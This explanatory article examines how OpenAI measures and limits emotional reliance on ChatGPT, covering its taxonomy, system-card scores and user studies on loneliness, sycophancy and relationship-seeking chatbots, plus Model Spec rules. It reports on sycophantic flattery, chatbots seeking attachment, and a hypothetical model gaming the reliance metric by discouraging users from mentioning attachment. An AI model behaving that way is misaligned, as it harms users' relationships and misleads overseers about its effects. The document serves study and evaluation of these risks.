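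Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour and policy, set out the company's thinking in the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* (2025). Jang observes that people have always treated objects as if they were alive, such as by naming their cars. ChatGPT differs because it answers, remembers what people told it and mirrors their tone. For someone lonely or upset, its steady attention can meet a real need. Jang worries that if millions of people turn to something "infinitely patient and positive", they may come to expect too much of each other, or find it easier to withdraw from demanding relationships.

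The essay separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems. OpenAI doesn't think science can settle the first question without clear tests, but researchers can study the second, and OpenAI's training decisions affect how conscious a model seems. The company could train a model to seem conscious but says it doesn't want to. Jang writes that giving ChatGPT a fictional past, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite "unhealthy dependence". OpenAI wants ChatGPT's default personality to be warm without trying to form emotional bonds.

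Some readers objected. One, who signed as Starling, wrote that people in such relationships are adults who understand what they are doing, and that OpenAI could address specific dangers by checking ages instead of restricting everyone. Starling also asked why OpenAI should intervene at all if the model is only code. Jang's distinction offers an answer, because a model can affect people through how it seems, whatever it is. The objection about adults is stronger. OpenAI's October definition partly meets it, since under it an attachment that does a person no harm is not emotional reliance.

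Jang had promised more evaluations of behaviour that might affect users emotionally. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance to its "baseline safety testing for future model releases", alongside mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania. Safety evaluations could block a launch, so concerns about reliance now had a more formal role in release decisions than the testers' unease had in April 2025.

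### How OpenAI teaches and grades the answers

OpenAI describes a process with five steps:

1. It defines the problem by mapping the ways in which people could come to harm.
2. It begins to measure the problem, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. It asks outside mental health and safety experts to review its definitions and policies.
4. It reduces the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
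5. It measures again, and makes further changes where necessary.

The process produces what OpenAI calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide that describes the features of sensitive conversations and the answers OpenAI does and doesn't want. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the wider project over several months. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated answers from different models or advised on the approach.

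In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. In the good answer, ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there to add to the good things people give them, not to replace those things. It points out that other people can surprise and challenge them, and asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier. An invented example of a bad answer might be "I'll always understand you better than they do."

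The good answer is kind and doesn't lecture, but it also says that ChatGPT is available at any time and ends with a question that invites the user to keep chatting. The question could help them work out why they avoid people, or it could start another hour of conversation. OpenAI would have to follow the user for longer to find out which.

OpenAI uses the taxonomy both to teach the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the taxonomy, but doesn't show whether the taxonomy is right. The April 2025 update had a similar weakness, because OpenAI used thumbs-ups in both training and testing. The reliance test is less likely to reward flattery, because clinicians helped shape its standard and user ratings don't determine it.

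### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI compared an updated version of GPT-5, which it deployed on 3 October, with two earlier models. It also estimated how often people showed signs of attachment.

| What OpenAI measured | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs of heightened attachment | 0.15% | No earlier figure |
| Messages showing such signs | 0.03% | No earlier figure |
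| Answers in recent traffic that did not fully comply with the taxonomy | About 80% fewer | GPT-5 from 15 August |
| Compliant answers in more than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | 97% | 50% for GPT-5 from 15 August |
| Undesired answers in difficult conversations, as rated by experts (n=507) | 42% fewer | GPT-4o |

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and 0.15% of them would be about 1.35 million people. But OpenAI counted possible signs of "heightened levels of emotional attachment", which is broader than its definition of reliance, so the figure may include people like the nurse while she still sees her friends.

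Most messages from the users OpenAI counted may show no signs of attachment, because the share of messages that do is only a fifth of the share of users counted. If these users send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows such signs. If they send three times as many, it is about one in 15.

The update produced 95% fewer failures on the automated test, about 80% fewer in traffic and 42% fewer in the experts' ratings. The 95% is calculated from the more exact scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which rose from 0.507 to 0.976, so failures fell from 49.3% to 2.4%. The three figures can all be right, but they can't be merged into one measure of improvement, because they come from different conversations and judges, and the experts compared the update with GPT-4o instead of the August GPT-5.

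OpenAI also chose the difficult conversations because earlier models were likely to handle them badly, so the 50% score doesn't mean the August model gave bad answers to half of all attached users. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI reported the reduction but not the rate before or after it. An 80% reduction could be from 10% to 2%, or from 1% to 0.2%.

These figures also don't show that fewer people became reliant. OpenAI published no earlier estimate to compare with the 0.15%. Adding the 0.15% to the figures for psychosis and suicide wouldn't give the total number of people at risk, because some users show signs of more than one problem.

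Experts agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time across the three areas of mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two experts labeling answers at random would agree 50% of the time if each called half of them undesirable, and 68% of the time if each called a fifth undesirable. A model that passes an automated grader 97% of the time may therefore still give many answers that a particular psychologist would call undesirable.

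### Why rare cases are hard to count

To estimate how many users are attached, OpenAI has to detect them in a very large number of ordinary conversations. A detector can miss people who are affected and flag people who aren't. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of affected users, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passes over 99% of unaffected users, which is its specificity. These are assumptions, as OpenAI did not publish either figure with its estimates. Out of a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and the detector flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is

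1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

This affects how OpenAI can reasonably respond to a flag. If it showed a message to everyone this detector flagged, 88% of the recipients would have been flagged by mistake. A gentle reminder to take a break would do them little harm, but they might be more annoyed if OpenAI moved them to a different model mid-conversation, as it does with some sensitive conversations.

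The detector would also flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. A company can correct for this if it knows how accurate its detector is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the company assumes a false-positive rate of 1%, it would estimate from the flags that 0.15% of users are affected. But if the true rate is 1.1%, the same number of flags would mean that only 0.04% are affected, and if it is 0.9%, that 0.26% are.

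OpenAI's detector may be much better than this one. If 0.15% is the share of users it flags, it must correctly leave unflagged at least 99.85% of unaffected users, since otherwise false alarms alone would exceed 0.15%. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly, and that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates are good enough to show that the problem affects a small percentage of users, which could still be very many people, but they are too uncertain to show whether reliance has risen or fallen by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

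### The score in later system cards

OpenAI has since reported reliance scores for several new models. The score is the share of answers that another model judges not to break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence, so 1 is perfect.

| Date | Model | Type of test | Score | Earlier model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5, October version | Fixed conversations | 0.976 | 0.507 (August version) |
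| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | Fixed | 0.945 | 0.986 (GPT-5, October version) |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Fixed | 0.785 | 0.812 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Fixed | 0.938 | 0.945 (GPT-5.1 Instant) |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Fixed | 0.955 | 0.785 (GPT-5.1 Thinking) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Simulated users | 0.992 | 0.952 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
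| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Simulated | 0.985 | 0.953 (GPT-5.2 Thinking) |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Simulated | 0.963 | 0.995 (GPT-5.3 Instant) |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated | 0.953 | 0.915 (GPT-5.5) |

Comparisons are safest within a row. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 in October but 0.688 sixteen days later, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). That change is larger than most of the differences between models in the table.

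The fixed test used very long conversations in which earlier models had already given bad answers, and OpenAI graded how the new model continued. OpenAI also measured GPT-5.1's answers in live A/B tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the fixed test but better in live use, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the live result. Such a split is possible because a model can handle the worst conversations less well while handling common ones better. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to get worse on both, though the live result was uncertain. The blogger Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its tests contained beyond the category names. OpenAI used the same kind of test for GPT-5.2 in December.

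In March 2026 OpenAI changed the test so that a simulated user reacts to the model's answers over a long conversation, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). Each conversation can now develop differently, which is closer to how reliance might grow. OpenAI also began reporting the share of all the model's answers that comply, instead of grading only the final one.

That share doesn't show how the failures are distributed across conversations. Suppose a model has 100 conversations and gives 20 answers in each. If it tells every user once that it needs them, every conversation contains a violation, but the score is 0.95. The score is the same if every answer in five conversations is a violation and the other 95 conversations have none. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.953 could reflect a distribution close to either of these.

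OpenAI has also tested models on conversations typical of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9904% of the model's answers would comply with its reliance policy, or about one violation in 10,000 answers, compared with one in 67 on the simulated test. The high rate is limited evidence that the model handles reliance well, because few conversations raise the issue. If 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment, a model could answer all of them badly and still comply 99.97% of the time.

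Some newer models have scored worse than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.7%, up from 0.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI says the change was not statistically significant and that it saw no increase in undesirable answers in online experiments. That may be right, but it suggests that the simulated test is too small or noisy to detect a sevenfold rise reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.915 for the larger GPT-5.5 model, down from 0.985 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about half of that loss, and the cheaper models Terra and Luna scored 0.976 and 0.957.

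For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI lists emotional reliance among six tests of how the model treats users under 18. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six, though its largest gains were on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. With users of any age, the model should not encourage exclusive relationships or ones that make people dependent. With teenagers, it should also not take part in romantic roleplay or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Because of this stricter standard, and because OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, the results don't continue the series in the table.

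### Whether to judge the answers or the outcome

All these tests grade what the model said. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that they check only whether an answer violated a policy, when what matters most is whether the answer helped or harmed the user.

OpenAI has good reasons to grade ChatGPT's answers. It controls what ChatGPT says but not whether a user's friends move away or their marriage ends. It can test answers before a release, while harm to a friendship may take months to appear. People often judge professionals the same way. A doctor who gives sound advice has done the job even if the patient ignores it. Grading answers is also less intrusive, since OpenAI doesn't have to investigate users' private lives or decide how many friends they should have.

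Some answers are also bad regardless of what the user does next. If ChatGPT tells a teenager that nobody else understands them, OpenAI can judge that answer to be bad without knowing whether the teenager later drops their friends.

But a model can comply with the policy and still leave more people reliant on it. Suppose OpenAI is choosing between two models. Model A gives compliant answers 96% of the time, and after three months 0.15% of its users are emotionally reliant. Model B complies 98% of the time, so it scores better on the reliance test. But it is also funnier and remembers more, and 0.30% of its users become reliant. They come back every night even though it often reminds them that other people matter.

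Product changes can have a similar effect. In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that can follow up with users by text and email. An assistant that writes first may take up more of someone's day, even if every message complies.

Encouraging someone to talk to a friend follows the policy, but it can also be useless if they have nobody to talk to, like one of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed.

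OpenAI uses the reliance test as a limit on how ChatGPT behaves. It trains the model to stay within the policy and checks before release that it does. OpenAI has not said that it rewards a model for leaving people less reliant, or that it would choose Model A over Model B. The system cards also don't give a minimum score for release.

OpenAI could go further by comparing the share of users who show signs of reliance under each version. By the same rule of thumb as for life satisfaction, detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% would take about 290,000 users in each group with a perfect detector, and about 2.5 million with the detector that is right about only 12% of the people it flags. ChatGPT has enough users for either, though OpenAI describes its A/B tests as relatively small.

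Even then, OpenAI would be counting only what people type. A model could lower the number by discouraging users from mentioning their attachment, for example by answering every affectionate remark with the same short speech about friends. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to ask some users how often they still see other people.

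## Effects on users: what the experiments have found

Researchers have asked several thousand chatbot users about their friendships, moods and loneliness, mostly with standard questionnaires. The UCLA Loneliness Scale asks how often people feel left out or lack company. The Lubben scale asks how many relatives and friends they see or could turn to for help, and the WHO-5 asks how cheerful, calm and rested they have felt over the past two weeks. The answers are self-reported and cover only some of what philosophers mean by wellbeing, but they can show whether one group of users is doing better than another.

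Researchers often give the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread. If someone starts in the middle of a group and their loneliness falls by 0.1 standard deviations, they become less lonely than about 54% of the group. If it falls by 0.2, they become less lonely than about 58%. Most of the effects measured over several weeks are about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations or smaller. A friend would hardly notice such a change in one person, but it could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

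### Heavy use and loneliness in the 2025 studies

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab published two studies in March 2025. For the first, OpenAI used automated classifiers to look for signs of affection, empathy or support in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as more than 3 million conversations and also describes a survey of more than 4,000 users. The vast majority of conversations showed none of these signs, and a small number of users accounted for a large share of those that did. Among the heaviest users of voice mode, this small group was also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

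Researchers can easily miss an effect on such a small group. If ChatGPT made 1% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation and didn't affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by only 0.005 standard deviations. The study also didn't randomize anything, so it shows who uses ChatGPT emotionally but not how that use affects them.

In the second study, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

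The assigned groups differed only slightly. After controlling for time spent, people using the neutral voice (model coefficient β = −0.04) or the expressive voice (β = −0.03) finished a little less lonely than people using text. They were also less dependent on the chatbot, but these advantages shrank with longer daily use. People assigned personal topics finished slightly lonelier (β = 0.03) but less dependent (β = −0.06) than those who chose their own topics.

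Controlling for time spent makes these comparisons less reliable, because the assigned version affected how long people used ChatGPT. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Although participants were assigned at random, those who typed for ten minutes a day may differ from those who talked for ten minutes a day.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month (β = 0.03) and spent less time with others (β = −0.05). They were also more dependent on the chatbot (β = 0.10) and reported more problematic use (β = 0.04). But participants chose how long to chat, averaging from one to 28 minutes a day, and whatever led some to chat for longer may also have made them lonely.

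Heavy users of a chatbot can finish a trial lonelier than everyone else even if the chatbot hasn't made anyone lonelier. Suppose 1,000 people start with a loneliness score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. During the month, 100 of them go through a break-up and their scores rise to 3, and 80 of these people start spending much longer with the chatbot. Another 120 people become heavy users just because they enjoy it. If the chatbot has no effect on anyone's score, the heavy users average 2.4 at the end and everyone else about 2.03. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't help here, since everyone started at 2. Even if the chatbot had lowered every heavy user's score by 0.2, their average would be 2.2, still higher than everyone else's.

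The trial also had no control group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, caused the declines.

More recent research on companion chatbots has a similar limitation. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links sustained use to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing, but the users had chosen to have a companion.

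### Two weeks without AI assistants

Researchers can avoid this problem by taking a product away from randomly chosen users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. It randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

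| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the trial | −0.10 (p = 0.03) |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 (p = 0.02) |
| Social support | +0.10 (p = 0.02) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (p = 0.05, just short of significance) |
| Mood and general wellbeing | No significant effect |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |

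A p-value of 0.03 means that if the longer break had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

Most of these participants (84%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company. Zhao and colleagues asked those who had taken the longer break how their social lives had changed. About 42% described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or negative change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would normally have sought from AI, for example by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Time spent working did not change significantly.

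This is awkward for a company that measures success by whether users did what they came for. Someone who gets a recipe from ChatGPT in a minute meets that measure, and nothing in the chat would suggest emotional reliance, but without ChatGPT they might have phoned their sister. The sister might have been busy, though, and people also value managing without asking for favours. Zhao and colleagues suggest designing assistants that help people work and talk with each other, and don't recommend giving up AI.

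How much time people had spent with AI each day made no difference to how much the longer break reduced their loneliness (β = 0.002), but people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more (β = −0.11). This is another reason to be cautious about the link between daily minutes and loneliness in the 2025 trial.

The main weakness is uneven dropout. About 86% of the longer-break group completed the final survey, compared with only 74% of the control group. If the control group lost the people who were doing best, the longer break would look more effective than it was. The extra dropouts could explain the whole effect only if their loneliness had fallen by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed. That seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data for dropout. But correcting for a much smaller bias could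 make the result non-significant.

People also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those who complied with the longer break earned an $80 bonus. Some may have expected to feel less lonely, or made an effort to see friends. The follow-up two weeks later is some evidence that the results weren't only due to initial enthusiasm, but only 442 people answered it.

The trial estimates the effect of giving up AI assistants altogether. It doesn't show whether a different version of ChatGPT would have left people less lonely.

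### What flattery does to other relationships

Several experiments have compared different versions of a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot randomly chosen to endorse or disapprove of their actions.

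After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers more highly, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it for similar questions. If two candidate versions of ChatGPT differed in this way, the one worse for users' relationships would probably score higher on both approval and return visits.

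Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one of the imagined disputes. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This result supports the view that a chatbot can be friendly without doing the harm that flattery does, though each person read only one reply.

These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. The comparison chatbot disapproved of users' actions, so its criticism may account for some of the difference by making people more contrite. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

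*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In one, 592 people described a personal problem and discussed it with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot then expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26).

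Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended the study less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to the people close to them. But they spent no less time with others, and their general mood was no different.

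The two experiments suggest that a chatbot may affect both how often people see others and how much they enjoy it. People who gave up AI in the deactivation trial saw others more often, while people in the sycophancy trial saw others as much as before but enjoyed it less. A company that counted only how often its users met their friends would miss the effect on enjoyment.

Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. They also planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, which makes it weaker evidence than a main outcome. In a separate study, they let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful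 advice.

### Liking, wanting and benefiting

Addiction psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. A smoker may crave a cigarette that they no longer much enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can similarly come to want a chatbot they no longer much enjoy, and whether chatbots leave people better off.

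They made five versions of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship with the user. To do this they found a direction in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, that corresponds to warm, personal, relationship-seeking behaviour. They then added a multiple of it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's usual activation, v is the direction and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the model joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Adjusting λ gave the researchers finer control than written instructions, which users can sometimes override.

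The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Each person talked to their version about either emotional topics or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

| What they measured | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| Liking: how engaging the first conversation was | +11 points out of 100 |
| Liking: how engaging the twentieth conversation was | +4 points |
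| Wanting: sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
| Wanting: intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Helpfulness of the conversations | No significant difference |
| Benefit: emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Benefit: social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions more at first and became more attached, but ended up no healthier. The intervals are narrow enough to make a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely, as well as a large harm from the extra warmth, so this null result is more informative than most. However, people assigned emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned politics.

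A company that compared the versions after a single conversation would overestimate how much more engaging people would find the warm ones after a month. If it then checked return visits, it might take people's growing attachment as further proof that the warm versions were better. The most appealing version was moderately warm, at λ = 0.5. When Kirk and colleagues compared 100 other models on the same scale, the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer.

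Some people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking versions produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used them, or for every 11 who also discussed emotional topics with them. Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of dependency, but they measured it only as a rising score on one question and falling scores on others, and they didn't show that these people were harmed. The trial was short, used a less capable model than ChatGPT and had no randomized group without a chatbot.

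People who like using chatbots for support often mention practical reasons. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine collected diaries from 24 frequent users and interviewed them. All 24 mentioned convenience, and one wrote of the chatbot that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". The study shows what attracts people to chatbots, but not whether that attraction is justified.

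Liking advice, and even acting on it, may not make people better off. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, randomly assigning most to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group, but their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

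One conversation is a weak treatment, and good career advice may take more than three weeks to improve wellbeing. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Among the people who received advice, Luettgau and colleagues did find that those whose chatbot knew their personal details reported higher wellbeing than those whose chatbot did not.

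### Trials that found benefits

Other trials have found that chatbots help people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, describes an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. In a six-week study of college students, those assigned a companion app designed to support wellness improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with those who weren't.

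Both results have weaknesses similar to those of the studies that found harm. The fading appeal of Kirk and colleagues' warm versions suggests that relief felt right after a conversation may not last. The students without the app knew they were getting nothing, so expectation may explain some of the difference. A companion designed for wellness may also do more good than a general assistant.

In another trial in the review, people texted every day with either an AI companion or a randomly chosen human peer. Loneliness fell more among those texting a person. But that group had briefly met their peers first, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have favored the human peers.

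The evidence is somewhat better for chatbots that deliver a structured treatment, such as exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider field, describes promising but mixed evidence that these chatbots relieve symptoms in the short term, and less established evidence for companion chatbots. According to the review, researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups but have not measured how much harm chatbots cause across the population.

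*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker became less lonely over two months. But participants chose how often to use it, so the study is no better evidence that use helps than the 2025 link with heavy use is evidence that it harms. For example, people who are already recovering from a loss may have more energy to try a new device.

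Randomized trials with older people are too small to show whether AI agents make them more or less lonely. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (2026) combines three trials, with 95 people in the treatment groups and 95 in the control groups. The average effect was a large fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, a range that includes both great benefit and serious harm.

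Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because researchers compared the chatbot with different things. It did better than YouTube and worse than a human peer, and people who gave up AI assistants often had someone else to ask. A chatbot may help someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, but replace someone else's conversation with a colleague. An average over all users would combine these two effects.

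### A trial that a company could run

An AI company can test which of two versions of its chatbot leaves users better off, a narrower question than most of these researchers asked. Google DeepMind has run a similar trial. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with a model that remembered earlier conversations, one that had details from a questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Many changes in how people saw the AI came with repeated use, whichever model they had. In a small pilot, the team noticed the model intensifying people's emotions, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

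The five-day trial was short and focused on how people treat AI and seek advice, not on their wellbeing. The four-week trial of 2025, which OpenAI took part in, measured loneliness but compared ways of using ChatGPT, not two candidates for release. None of the checks that OpenAI described in May 2025 follows users for weeks to see how they are doing.

Suppose OpenAI has to choose between Version A and a warmer Version B. It could proceed as follows:

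1. Ask adults to volunteer, and record how lonely they are, how satisfied they are with their lives and how often they see friends.
2. Publish the main outcome and the rule for deciding between the versions before the trial starts.
3. Randomly give each volunteer one version for eight weeks, without saying which.
4. Repeat the questions after eight weeks and again a month later, including to people who have stopped using ChatGPT, since they may be the unhappiest.
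5. Compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, however much they used it.

The third step would fix a weakness of the deactivation trial, because people can't easily adjust their answers when they don't know which version they have. The fifth would avoid the mistake of comparing heavy users with light ones.

An average over all users could hide an important effect on a small group. If the warmer version lowers wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations among the 10% of users who often seek personal advice, and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.02. As in the life-satisfaction example, detecting that would take about 40,000 people per group. If OpenAI recruited only people who often seek advice, it would need about 400 per group. It would have to select them by their behaviour before the trial, because the warmer version might encourage people to ask for more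 advice.

The result would then have to influence the decision. Suppose 40,000 people in each group answer, and more of Version B's users return each day, but their wellbeing is 0.02 standard deviations lower than that of Version A's users (95% interval about −0.034 to −0.006). A company that treats wellbeing as its target would release A, while one that treats it as a limit, and decided beforehand to accept losses of up to 0.05 standard deviations, would release B.

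The strongest practical objection to the trial is its length. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year, so a twelve-week trial would often finish after the next update had come out. But OpenAI could test lasting features, such as warmth, memory or follow-up questions, rather than whole models, roughly as Kirk and colleagues did with five levels of warmth. The results could guide several later releases. OpenAI could also release a new version to most people and keep a small group of volunteers on the old one for longer.

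Such trials also raise an ethical problem, because a company would be deliberately giving people a version it suspects is harmful. Kirk and colleagues obtained ethical approval and consent, and monitored participants throughout. A company could do the same and stop early if one group got clearly worse. Releasing the version without a trial would expose far more people to the same risk, and the company would learn less from it.

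Even a large trial would not detect very rare harm. If a crisis happens to one user in 10,000 under Version A and two in 10,000 under Version B, a trial with 40,000 users in each group would have about four cases under A and eight under B. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the company would still need its safety tests and a way to investigate individual cases.

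## Written rules: what the Model Spec says about engagement and sycophancy

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how every version of ChatGPT should answer. Staff use it when they train and test models, and anyone can read it and complain when ChatGPT doesn't follow it.

OpenAI published the first edition in 2024. When it released the flattering update, the current edition was the OpenAI Model Spec of 11 April 2025. OpenAI's release notes list four updates between then and August 2026, with these changes to the rules on engagement and sycophancy:

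| Subject | April 2025 | Later changes | Who can override the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | OpenAI already had a rule against it | 18 August 2026: clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises | Users and developers, by explicit instruction |
| Goals other than following instructions | No separate section | 12 September 2025: "No other objectives" | Nobody |
| Users' relationships with other people | No separate section | 27 October 2025: "Respect real-world ties" | Nobody |
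| Users aged 13 to 17 | No separate principles | 18 December 2025: "Under-18 Principles"; 18 August 2026: clearer rules on how the model relates to teenagers | Nobody |

### Who can override a rule

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. The OpenAI Model Spec of 27 October 2025 has five levels, from highest to lowest:

- **Root:** Nobody can override these rules in a conversation, not even OpenAI through a system prompt.
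- **System:** OpenAI can change these rules through a system prompt, for example to suit a user's age, but developers and users can't.
- **Developer:** Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override these rules, but their users can't.
- **User:** Users can override these rules too, but only by asking explicitly.
- **Guideline:** The model can depart from these rules when the context suggests that the user would want it to. Someone who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask for swearing.

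In April 2025 OpenAI's Model Spec called its top level of authority "Platform" and gave OpenAI's system prompts the same authority as the fixed rules. In September OpenAI renamed that level "Root" and put it above system prompts. Under its own rules, OpenAI can therefore no longer suspend a root rule for something like a sales campaign by using a system prompt. It would have to edit the Spec, where readers could see the change.

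### Flattery on request

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model that it exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". If a question has a factual answer, the facts the model gives should stay the same however the user phrases the question. If someone asks for a critique, the model should give constructive feedback and not be "a sponge that doles out praise".

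One example is a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room at 10:30 pm. Both sample answers praise the poem, but OpenAI counts one as a violation because it doesn't mention that the poem lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The model can be warm as long as it also gives the criticism. OpenAI also rules out white lies, such as assuring someone who has cheated on their girlfriend that she will forgive them.

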